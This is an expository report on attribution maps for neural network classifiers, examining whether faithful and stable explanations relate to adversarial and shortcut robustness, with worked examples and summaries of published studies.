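# Whether faithful and stable explanations make neural networks more interpretable and more robust

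## Attribution maps, faithfulness, stability and robustness

A neural network classifies images or texts using millions of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reason for a decision directly from them. A common substitute is an attribution map, which scores each feature of an input (each pixel of an image, or each word of a text) by how much it mattered to the network's output. Software usually displays the scores as a heatmap over the input. If a network predicts a disease from a scan, the map can show a doctor which part of the scan led to the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes such maps as among the dominant interfaces between complex models and the people who use them.

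A good attribution map matches what the network computes and changes little when the input changes slightly. The network itself should also keep giving the right answer under attack. Researchers often assume that these properties occur together, but the assumption is hard to state because the terms are used inconsistently. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that what one work calls robustness, another calls stability or even fidelity. Each term needs a single meaning before anyone can judge whether the assumption is right.

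### Four ways to compute a map

A classifier takes an input $x$ with features $x_1, \dots, x_d$ and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. We write $f(x)$ for the logit of one class, say "gazelle". An attribution map for that class is a list of $d$ numbers, $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$.

The simplest map is the input gradient:

$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

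This is the rate at which the logit changes with feature $i$ when everything else is held fixed. One backward pass through the network computes all $d$ rates, so the map takes little compute.

A gradient map can miss a feature's contribution where $f$ is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-variable example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so the map assigns no importance to the only feature.

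A second map multiplies the gradient by the feature's own value:

$$\phi_i(x) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The reason for multiplying attributions by the input comes from linear models, where a feature's weight times its value is exactly what it adds to the total. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes a side effect of this multiplication for images. If black is encoded as 0, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network recognizes the ball correctly, because the product there is zero. The multiplication also makes maps look sharper, though some of that sharpness may come from the photograph itself.

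Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with the flat spots. The user picks a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of a signal, often an all-black image, and the method adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

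In the flat example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the feature a score of 1, the full change in output. The scores always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with about 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

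A drawback of integrated gradients is that the scores depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey take $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. From a baseline of $(0,0)$ the two features get ½ each, while from $(1,0)$ they get 0 and 1. Both results are valid because they compare the input with different baselines. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their method is the only one that satisfies a short list of axioms. Others later found counterexamples to those uniqueness claims, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients within a class of attribution methods.

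SmoothGrad goes after a different trouble, which is noise. Raw gradient maps tend to speckle, with bright pixels scattered where a person sees nothing of interest. Smilkov and colleagues traced the gradient at one pixel along a path so short that the first and last images look identical to a human, and found that it swung widely on the way. Their remedy is to add random noise to the input $n$ times and average the resulting gradients:

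$$\phi(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

They found that noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range usually looked best and that more than about 50 samples added little. They acknowledged that the speckle might instead accurately show how the network decides. Sarpong and Commey show that, in expectation, the signed average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of $f$, in which each output is an average over the neighbourhood. Many implementations average absolute values instead, and the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

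For $f = 3a - b$ at $a = 1$, $b = 2$, the output is 1 and the gradient is $(3, -1)$. SmoothGrad also gives $(3, -1)$, because it averages gradients and the gradient here is constant. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zeros both give $(3, -2)$, which sums to the output. Both scores for $b$ are correct, because raising $b$ by one unit lowers the output by 1, while setting it to 2 instead of 0 lowers the output by 2. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, call maps of rates local and maps of total contributions global, and insist that maps be compared only with others of the same kind.

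### Faithfulness and plausibility

A map is faithful if it accurately reflects what the network computes. It is plausible if it convinces people, usually because it highlights what they would have pointed to themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers often confused the two and that this was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust a wrong account of the decision, and a more convincing explanation makes the error worse.

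A system can easily produce explanations that are plausible but not faithful. For example, a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people could comment on a classifier's decisions, and its comments would sound right without depending on how the classifier reached them. Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a subtler case, in which heatmaps highlight random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the maps that highlight words and would make better decisions with them, although every map misreports what drove the output. They conclude that neither human ratings nor users' success can measure faithfulness. They also recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, arguing that any explanation simpler than the model must lose something.

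An experiment by Yeh and colleagues illustrates the difference between plausible and faithful explanations. They built images with a photograph of a bird or a frog in one half and a written caption in the other, and trained two classifiers, both more than 95 percent accurate. One relied only on the photograph and the other only on the caption. The caption classifier scored 98 percent on captions alone and 50 percent, no better than chance, on photographs alone. A person asked where the frog is will mark the photograph, which is a plausible explanation of the caption classifier's prediction but an unfaithful one, because that classifier doesn't rely on the photograph.

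### Infidelity

To put a number on faithfulness without asking anyone's opinion, Yeh and colleagues treat a map as a prediction. If the scores are right, they should forecast how far the output moves when someone changes the input. Let $I$ be a random change to the input, drawn from some chosen distribution. The infidelity of a map $\phi$ is the average squared error of its forecasts:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi(f,x) - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\big)^2\Big]$$

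A lower score is better. In the earlier example, $f = 3a - b$ at $(1, 2)$, the map $(1, 1)$ predicts a change of 1 when $a$ increases by 1. The true change is 3, so the squared error is 4. When $b$ increases by 1, the map again predicts a change of 1, but the true change is $-1$, so the squared error is also 4. The gradient map $(3, -1)$ predicts both changes exactly.

The map with the lowest infidelity depends on the choice of $I$. If $I$ changes one feature at a time by a vanishingly small amount, the best map is the plain gradient. If $I$ takes the input to a baseline in one step, the best maps are those whose scores satisfy completeness once multiplied by the size of that step. Yeh and colleagues showed that several popular methods are each optimal for some choice of $I$, so infidelity ranks maps only relative to the kind of change the user has chosen. In the bird-and-frog study, they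 took $I$ to be the removal of one half of the picture, and 16 people tried to tell from the maps which half a classifier relied on. Participants were right 88 percent of the time with the map built to minimize infidelity, and 47 to 53 percent of the time with the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients.

Under a more recent definition, given in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), an attribution is faithful only if its scores predict the effects of a family of interventions within a set tolerance and training prepared the model for inputs altered in that way. The second condition is new, and it addresses a common concern that replacing part of a picture with a grey square may change a network's output merely because the network was never trained on such pictures.

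### Stability

Stability concerns the map alone. Yeh and colleagues measure its opposite, max-sensitivity, as the largest change in the map that any small change of input can bring about:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\mathrm{MAX}}(\phi, f, x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \big\|\phi(f, y) - \phi(f, x)\big\|$$

Here $r$ is the radius of the neighbourhood. (Sundararajan and colleagues use "sensitivity" for something unrelated, the axiom that a feature which alone changes the output must get a nonzero score.)

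The toy function shows what this measure can and cannot detect. In the table, infidelity is the average over two equally likely cases, one where $a$ changes by 1 and one where $b$ does.

| Map for $f = 3a - b$ at $(1, 2)$ | Scores | Infidelity | Max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | $(3, -1)$ | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | $(3, -2)$ | 0.5 | $3r$ |
| The same scores for every input | $(1, 1)$ | 4 | 0 |

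The explanation in the bottom row is perfectly stable but useless. Yeh and colleagues point out that the most stable explanation possible is a constant one, which ignores both the input and the network. Gradient times input, in the middle row, loses half a point only because unit steps are the wrong test for a map of total contributions. If we set $a$ or $b$ to zero instead, its scores match the true changes exactly. Its scores change with the input, as they should, because the contributions change too.

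### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Adversarial robustness is a property of the network's predictions. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly to make the network get it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a one-step way to make them, the fast gradient sign method. The method takes the gradient of the network's loss (a number that is high when the network is wrong) with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and shifts every pixel by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ in that direction. The simplest attribution map also uses a gradient with respect to the input, which is a reason to suspect a link between explanation and robustness.

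Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why the attack works, using only a linear model. If $n$ weights have average size $m$, the shift moves the output by $\epsilon m n$. With enough pixels, imperceptible changes to each one add up to a large change in the output. A logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6 percent error had 99 percent error under the attack, with $\epsilon = 0.25$ on pixels running from 0 to 1.

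That result already shows that a stable attribution map does not imply adversarial robustness. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so the gradient map of its output never changes and is exactly right, yet the model fails under adversarial attack. The same is true of the toy function if the sign of its output determines the class. Lowering $a$ and raising $b$ by $\epsilon$ lowers the output by $4\epsilon$, and any $\epsilon$ above 0.25 flips the decision while the map stays at $(3, -1)$.

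Stability and robustness get mixed up partly because researchers test them with the same tools. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, note that studies of stability commonly take small perturbations from the literature on attacks and compare maps before and after applying them. But a network may process two images very differently even if they look alike to a person. In one demonstration, adding uniform noise of at most 0.05 per pixel produced near-copies of an image, and the network misclassified about half of them. A difference between the maps for two such copies may therefore reflect a real change in what the network computes. The paper proposes calling two inputs similar only if the inputs are close and the predicted class's logits are also close, so that the test measures the attribution method rather than the network's own weaknesses. Mehrpanah, Gamba and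 Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, still use "adversarial robustness of attributions" for what this report calls stability, which they regard as a fundamental requirement for reliable explanations.

The standard defence against attack is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote as a contest between two players:

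$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $y$ the correct label, $L$ the loss, and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of changes the attacker may make, for instance any change of at most $\epsilon$ per pixel. The inner maximum is the attack. It starts from a training image and takes several small steps that each raise the loss, bringing the total change back within $\mathcal{S}$ after every step. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked image instead of the original. The procedure computes new attacks as the weights change.

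Mądry and colleagues reported accuracy above 89 percent on handwritten digits and 46 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, against the strongest attacks they tried. They also found that a network must be considerably larger to resist attacks than to classify clean images. Robustness of this kind is always relative to $\mathcal{S}$, so a network that withstands tiny changes to every pixel may not withstand a rotation or a new background.

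### Shortcut robustness

Coping with new backgrounds requires a different kind of robustness. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data drawn in the same way as the training data but fails when conditions change. A network that has seen cows mostly on grass may fail on a cow at the beach. Similarly, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied on each hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

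An ordinary test set cannot expose a network's reliance on a misleading cue, because the cue still goes with the correct label, so the test has to break that link. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) put pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and, in one version, added a corner square whose colour matched the correct label in up to 95 percent of training images. They then measured shortcut robustness as accuracy on images where the square's colour was random, and scored it separately from the plausibility and faithfulness of the network's attribution maps.

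Adversarial robustness and shortcut robustness need not occur together. An attacker limited to faint changes cannot erase a bold metal token from an image, so a network could rely on the token, withstand every permitted attack, and still fail at the next hospital. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) showed that adversarial training can even increase a model's reliance on misleading cues, while *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) identified conditions under which adversarial perturbations reduce it.

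### The assumption as three claims

With the terms fixed, the idea that good explanations and robust predictions come together splits into three claims:

1. Robust networks have better maps. Train a network to resist attack, and its attribution maps improve.
2. Better maps make networks robust. Train a network so that its maps improve, and its predictions become harder to upset.
3. Stable maps are faithful. If a map barely changes between similar inputs, it reflects what the network computes.

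In the first two, "better" can mean more plausible, more stable or more faithful. A gradient map that looks cleaner after adversarial training has so far been shown only to be more plausible.

Each claim can hold without the others. Even if every network that resists attack has clean maps, fragile networks might have them too, in which case cleaning up a map would not protect a network. Even if improving the maps always brings robustness, some networks could become robust in another way and keep messy maps. Whether stable maps are faithful is a separate question about how well a map matches a computation, and that computation may be easy to attack even when the match is good. For example, the function $3a - b$ has a stable and faithful gradient map but no resistance to attack.

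Jacovi and Goldberg found that many researchers treat a method as unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. It does not follow that stable maps are faithful, and the constant map $(1, 1)$ is a counterexample. It is still debatable whether stabilising a map that does derive from the network brings it closer to what the network computes. Yeh and colleagues note the risk that the network itself may be unstable, in which case a more stable map would describe it less well.

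## The view that robust networks have more interpretable attribution maps

The claim that robust networks have more interpretable attribution maps goes back to a side observation in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), a study of why adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The researchers plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel for networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of ImageNet (labelled photographs). They processed the gradients only by rescaling them and clipping extreme values. The gradients looked like noise in ordinarily trained networks, but in adversarially trained ones they followed visible features such as the edges of the pictured object. The researchers also altered images by following the gradient much further than any attack used in training. With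 a robust network, this often turned the image into something a person could take for another class, while with an ordinary network it only made the image noisier. Tsipras and colleagues called these experiments exploratory.

Adversarial training is not the only way to get this effect. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found it under randomized smoothing, a defence that replaces a network's output with its average over noisy copies of the input:

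$$\hat{f}_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x + \epsilon)\big]$$

The averaging provably keeps the prediction the same within some distance of $x$. Kaur and colleagues smoothed a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, and repeatedly changed photographs in the direction that raised the score of a chosen class, which made them look like that class. When they started from blurry random seeds instead, they got recognizable but incoherent objects, such as several overlapping solar dishes. More noise in the smoothing tended to produce one whole object, while less noise tended to scatter the object's features around the picture.

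A SmoothGrad map is the gradient of a smoothed network, so SmoothGrad maps and the gradients of robust networks may look clean for the same reason. The same map can also describe the smoothed network exactly but the original network only approximately.

In both studies the researchers judged the pictures by eye, so this is evidence about plausibility. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) goes further, stating that robust models "produce more faithful and reliable explanations". Whether that follows depends on why the gradients change, and there are several possible reasons.

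### Why the maps become sparse

Tsipras and colleagues offered a toy model of their own, in which the label is $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature matches the label 95 percent of the time. There are also $d$ weak features, each of which is shifted towards the label by a tiny amount $\eta$ but also has much larger random noise. A classifier that averages the weak features can be right more than 99 percent of the time, because the noise cancels. But an attacker who shifts every weak feature by $2\eta$ away from the label reverses the average, and accuracy falls below 1 percent. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95 percent accurate with or without the attack. They proved that, on this data, any classifier with at least 99 percent accuracy on clean inputs has at most 19 percent accuracy under attack.

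Both classifiers are linear, so each one's gradient map is its list of weights. The averaging classifier's map is spread evenly over the $d$ weak features, while the robust classifier's map highlights a single feature. The robust classifier's map is easier to read, but the averaging classifier's map describes its classifier just as accurately, because that classifier relies on every weak feature.

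In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) give a more general reason for the bright spots. An attacker who may change each feature by at most $\epsilon$, as in the fast gradient sign method, can move a linear score $w^\top x$ by up to $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Training against this attack therefore works much like penalizing the sum of the absolute gradient entries (the $\ell_1$ norm), which tends to set small entries to zero.

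For example, suppose feature $b$ always equals half of feature $a$ in the data. A classifier can compute the same score as $a$ alone or as $0.8a + 0.4b$. If an attacker can change each feature by up to $\epsilon$, they can shift the first score by $\epsilon$ and the second by $1.2\epsilon$, so adversarial training favours the first, whose map is $(1, 0)$. If the limit is instead on the Euclidean length of the whole change, they can shift the first by $\epsilon$ but the second by only $0.89\epsilon$, so training favours the second, whose map is $(0.8, 0.4)$. Each map correctly describes its own classifier, but how sparse it is depends on the attack used in training.

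Lunk and colleagues proved their result for two-layer ReLU networks that separate two classes. They let the training set and the network grow while the permitted attack shrinks at a suitable rate, and they studied an objective that coincides with adversarial training for certain losses. Its solutions approach a Bayes optimal classifier, which is one that nobody could beat even with perfect knowledge of how the data arise. Where several classifiers tie for best, training selects one that minimizes

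$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1 \, \mu(x)\, dx + \alpha\,[f]$$

Here $\mu$ is the density of the data, $[f]$ measures the complexity of the function and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. This accounts for sparsity but not for resemblance, since a sparse map could have its few bright pixels anywhere.

### Distance to the boundary and resemblance to the input

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, set out to explain the resemblance. They define the robustness of a classifier at an input $x$ as the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary, that is, the length of the smallest change that alters the predicted class. Consider a linear classifier that predicts one class if $w^\top x$ is positive and the other if it is negative. The quickest way to the boundary is straight along the weight vector, where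 each unit of distance changes the score by $\|w\|$. The distance is therefore

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w^\top x|}{\|w\|} = \|x\| \, |\cos\theta|$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the input and the weights. But the weights are also the gradient map. The same number measures how closely the map lines up with the input, which Etmann and colleagues call alignment and write as $\alpha(x)$. For this kind of classifier, robustness and alignment are equal.

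A classifier with weights $(3, 4)$ gives the input $(3, 4)$ a score of 25. The weights have length 5, so the input is 5 away from the decision boundary, and the smallest change that reaches the boundary moves the input to $(0, 0)$. A classifier with weights $(4, -2)$ gives the same input a score of 4. Its weights have length about 4.47, so the distance is only about 0.89, and moving the input to $(2.2, 4.4)$ is enough. The robust classifier's map is identical to the input, so if the input were a photograph, the map would look like it. The fragile classifier's map would not, because it gives the larger feature a negative value.

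Most classifiers also add a constant $c$ to the score. The distance is then $|w^\top x + c| / \|w\|$, and the equality between distance and alignment weakens to a bound, $\rho(x) \le \alpha(x) + |c|/\|w\|$. The constant matters because it depends on how the image is stored. Subtracting 5 from both features changes the input from $(3, 4)$ to $(-2, -1)$ and the robust classifier's score to $3a + 4b + 35$. The classifier makes the same decisions and the boundary is still 5 away, but the alignment drops to 2. Etmann and colleagues acknowledge that alignment varies with shifts, normalization and colour space, and warn against equating it with interpretability.

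A ReLU network is linear in pieces, and its biases play the role of the constant. Etmann and colleagues showed that any logit $f_i$ of such a network splits exactly into two parts:

$$f_i(x) = x^\top \nabla_x f_i(x) + \sum_k b_k \frac{\partial f_i(x)}{\partial b_k}$$

The first part is the sum of the gradient-times-input scores, and the second is the contribution of the biases $b_k$. Now take the gap between the logit of the predicted class and that of its nearest rival. Write $g$ for the gradient of this gap and $\beta$ for the biases' contribution to it. Dividing the gap by $\|g\|$ gives an estimate $\tilde{\rho}$ of the distance to the boundary, as if the network were linear all the way there, and

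$$\tilde{\rho}(x) \le \frac{|x^\top g|}{\|g\|} + \frac{|\beta|}{\|g\|}$$

If the bias term is small, an input can be far from the boundary only if the gradient of the gap lines up with the input. But a prediction can be fragile even when its map is well aligned, because the gradient term and the bias term can have opposite signs and cancel. People usually look at a map of the predicted class alone, which adds another error term for the angle between that map's gradient and $g$.

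To test the relation, Etmann and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient, which makes a network harder to attack. They varied the penalty to produce 16 networks for MNIST and a series of ResNet-50s for ImageNet. The median alignment rose steadily with the median robustness on ImageNet, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off.

Among individual MNIST images, those far from the decision boundary also had well-aligned maps, but on ImageNet none of the networks showed a visible correlation between distance and alignment. More robust ImageNet networks have better-aligned maps on average, but a map that resembles its photograph doesn't indicate that the prediction for that photograph is robust.

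Etmann and colleagues traced these differences to the biases. In the least robust ImageNet network, the typical size of the linear part $x^\top g$ was about 40 percent of the typical gap, and in the most robust it was almost 100 percent. The penalty had made the network behave more like the linear classifier in the derivation. On MNIST, the linear part began at nearly 100 percent of the gap and dropped suddenly below 50 percent at about the level of robustness where alignment stopped rising.

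These percentages also bear on faithfulness. The linear part is the sum of the gradient-times-input scores for the gap, so as robustness increased on ImageNet, those scores came to account for nearly all of a typical gap. This is close to completeness, and it makes the map more faithful in this respect. On MNIST, increasing robustness eventually reduced the share of the gap that the scores accounted for.

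### Gradients that stay on the data manifold

Another explanation involves the data manifold, the thin region of input space where realistic images lie. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, used a generative model to find a realistic counterpart for any image and measured the distance between the two. Adversarial examples against adversarially trained networks lay closer to the manifold than those against ordinary networks, and training with stronger attacks brought them closer still. Kim and colleagues conjectured that ordinary training leaves the decision boundary tilted along directions in which the data hardly vary, and that adversarial training removes this tilt. Because the loss gradient is generally perpendicular to the boundary, the tilt makes it point away from realistic images.

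Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, made the idea precise. At a point on the manifold, they split any small noise $u$ into a part that runs along the manifold and a part $u_{\text{off}}$ at right angles to it. A network is off-manifold robust if the second part causes little of its response to noise. They split the gradient in the same way and proved that, as the noise shrinks to zero,

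$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u) - f(x))^2\big]} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

Tiny noise $u$ changes the output by $u^\top \nabla f$. If the noise has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the mean squared change is $\sigma^2 \|\nabla f\|^2$ in total and $\sigma^2 \|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2$ for the off-manifold part. The off-manifold share is therefore $\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2 / \|\nabla f\|^2$, which depends only on the gradient. So ignoring unrealistic changes and having a gradient that lies along the manifold are the same property.

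In the example with input $(3, 4)$, suppose all realistic inputs lie on the line through $(0, 0)$ and $(3, 4)$. The weights $(3, 4)$ point along this line, so off-manifold noise causes none of that classifier's response. The weights $(4, -2)$ have length 4.47 but a component of only 0.8 along the line, so off-manifold noise causes 97 percent of that classifier's response.

To explain why training would produce such gradients, Srinivas and colleagues first consider the Bayes optimal classifier. Suppose the task is to tell cats from dogs, and the background carries no information about the animal. They call the animal the signal and the background the distractor. Changing the background does not change the true probability of "cat", so the optimal classifier's gradient is zero there and its map highlights the animal. They prove that this classifier's gradients lie on the signal in general,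 and hypothesize that people find gradients meaningful exactly when they do so.

What counts as signal depends on the dataset. If cows in the training photographs usually stand on grass, the grass is informative about the label and so is part of the signal by this definition. Srinivas and colleagues note that when a dataset has many varied classes, the whole image may be signal, and even the ideal classifier's gradients would then not highlight any particular part of it.

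The step from ideal classifiers to robust ones rests on experiments and an informal argument. A penalty on gradient length treats all directions alike, but the network needs a gradient only along the manifold to tell the classes apart. Training can therefore shrink the off-manifold part without increasing the classification loss. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof of this.

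Their experiments used small ResNets on CIFAR-10, made robust to many different degrees by adversarial training, smoothing or gradient penalties. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. To judge how natural a gradient looked, they compared it with the direction in which a diffusion model (an image generator) would change the picture to make it more typical, using a standard measure of visual similarity. They found three regimes:

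| Regime | Response to off-manifold noise | Response to on-manifold noise | Accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Strong | Strong | High | Noisy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Much reduced | About the same | High | Most natural-looking |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Reduced | Falls steeply | Less natural again |

More robustness does not always make the map look better, because past a certain point the network stops responding to realistic differences between images, and its gradients and accuracy both deteriorate. In another experiment, Srinivas and colleagues added a letter "A" to images of digits as a distractor. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

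That result is stronger evidence than a good-looking picture because it concerns what the network responds to. The comparison with the diffusion model instead compares the gradient with a model of the data, so a high score shows that the classifier has learned something like the structure of natural images. An excessively robust network scores worse, even though its gradient is still the exact rate at which its output changes.

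### Gradients and the nearest boundary

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) comes closest to making a case for faithfulness. "Normal" here means perpendicular. Wang and colleagues argue that a classifier's attribution map should explain why the input falls on one side of the decision boundary. For a linear classifier, the gradient does this because it is perpendicular to the boundary.

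A ReLU network divides the input space into many flat-sided cells and is linear inside each, so the gradient at $x$ describes only the cell that contains $x$. If the nearest piece of the decision boundary lies in another cell, the gradient at $x$ may be far from perpendicular to it, and may not be perpendicular to any actual piece of the boundary.

Wang and colleagues showed when this error is small. Let $x'$ be the nearest boundary point and $n$ the perpendicular vector there. If the gradient map $\phi$ changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance around $x$, as far out as $x'$, then

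$$\|n - \phi(x)\| \le \lambda \, \|x - x'\|$$

The bound depends on the distance to the boundary, $\|x - x'\|$, and on how steady the map is. A more robust network has a more distant boundary, which by itself loosens the bound, so the bound tightens only if the map becomes steadier by a greater factor. Wang and colleagues rely on earlier findings that robust predictions and stable maps go together. But *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) later found that adversarial training can leave maps less stable relative to changes in the logits.

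Wang and colleagues approximated the nearest boundary point by running several attacks and keeping the closest adversarial example. They then measured the distance between the gradient at the image and the gradient at that point. On ImageNet, this distance averaged 8.48 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and between 0.41 and 2.25 for three adversarially trained ones. Part of this drop may occur because adversarial training makes gradients smaller overall, as Lunk and colleagues found. Smaller vectors are closer together even when the angle between them is the same. The measure depends on the gradients' length as well as their direction, since two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, far less than 8.48.

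Wang and colleagues also proposed using the boundary directly. Their boundary-based version of Integrated Gradients takes the nearest adversarial example as its baseline in place of a black image. They tested it on 1,500 ImageNet photographs in which people had drawn a box around the object, and measured the share of the attribution inside the box:

| Method | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
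|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Boundary-based Integrated Gradients | 0.54 | 0.74 |

Every method did better on the robust network. But the gradient and ordinary Integrated Gradients did not improve on another measure, the overlap between the box and the pixels with positive scores. Wang and colleagues caution that some boxes miss relevant objects and others are too large.

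Whether this makes the gradient more faithful depends on what the map is supposed to explain. The gradient describes exactly how the logit responds to tiny changes at $x$ in both networks. It can still badly misrepresent the decision when a network's boundary is highly curved, and smoother boundaries do make it a more accurate explanation of the decision.

### Which attribution methods benefit

If robust networks based their decisions on better evidence, every reasonable attribution method should show it. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) tested nine methods on 12 convolutional networks, the standard type of image network at the time. Ten of these were ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five designs, and the other two were trained on a mixture of real and adversarial images.

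The methods were of three types. Gradient-based methods include the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. CAM-based methods, such as GradCAM, build a coarse heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer. Perturbation-based methods, such as LIME and RISE, hide or blur parts of the image and record how the score changes.

Two of the tests checked whether the map pointed to the object inside a hand-drawn box. Robust networks did significantly better with all three gradient-based methods, but there was no significant difference with the CAM-based and perturbation-based methods. Those two families include GradCAM and RISE, which were among the best methods throughout.

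This pattern suggests that ordinary and robust networks may rely on roughly the same regions of the image, at least at the coarse scale of these heatmaps, and that adversarial training may mostly change the fine detail of the gradient. It doesn't prove this, because a coarse heatmap might not show differences in which details within the object matter. But the pattern does mean that "robust networks are more explainable" is too broad a claim about attribution maps in general.

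The other two tests were meant to measure faithfulness without boxes, and they gave opposite results. The Deletion test blanks out pixels, starting with those scored highest in the map, and a map does better if the class probability falls quickly. The Insertion test adds pixels to a blank image in the same order, and a map does better if the probability rises quickly. Robust networks did better on Deletion with every family of methods, while ordinary networks always did better on Insertion.

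Nourelahi and colleagues found that confidence explained most of this. The ordinary ResNet-50 gave its predicted class an average probability of 0.89, compared with 0.56 for the robust one. A less confident network has lower probabilities along the whole curve, which improves its Deletion score and worsens its Insertion score, whatever the map looks like. Across networks, the correlation between average confidence and the Deletion score was 0.88. They recommend against using either test to compare networks whose confidence differs this much.

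The robust ResNet-50 had cleaner gradients but classified only 56 percent of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 76 percent for the ordinary one. The networks trained on mixed images were about as accurate as ordinary ones, at about 77 percent, and their maps scored between those of the ordinary and robust networks in the box tests.

### From resemblance to faithfulness

The two classifiers for the input $(3, 4)$ directly test whether a network's robustness implies that its maps are faithful. The table lists their differences alongside the two measures of map quality from Yeh and colleagues, infidelity and max-sensitivity. Lower is better for both.

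| | Weights $(3, 4)$ | Weights $(4, -2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the boundary | 5 | 0.89 |
| Alignment of map and input | 5 | 0.89 |
| Response due to off-manifold noise | 0% | 97% |
| Infidelity of the gradient map, unit changes | 0 | 0 |
| Max-sensitivity of the gradient map | 0 | 0 |

The first classifier is more than five times as robust as the second, and its map looks like the input. The gradient describes both classifiers exactly, so robustness changed how closely the map resembles the input but not how faithful it is. The map $(4, -2)$ looks wrong only because its classifier behaves in a way that a person would not expect.

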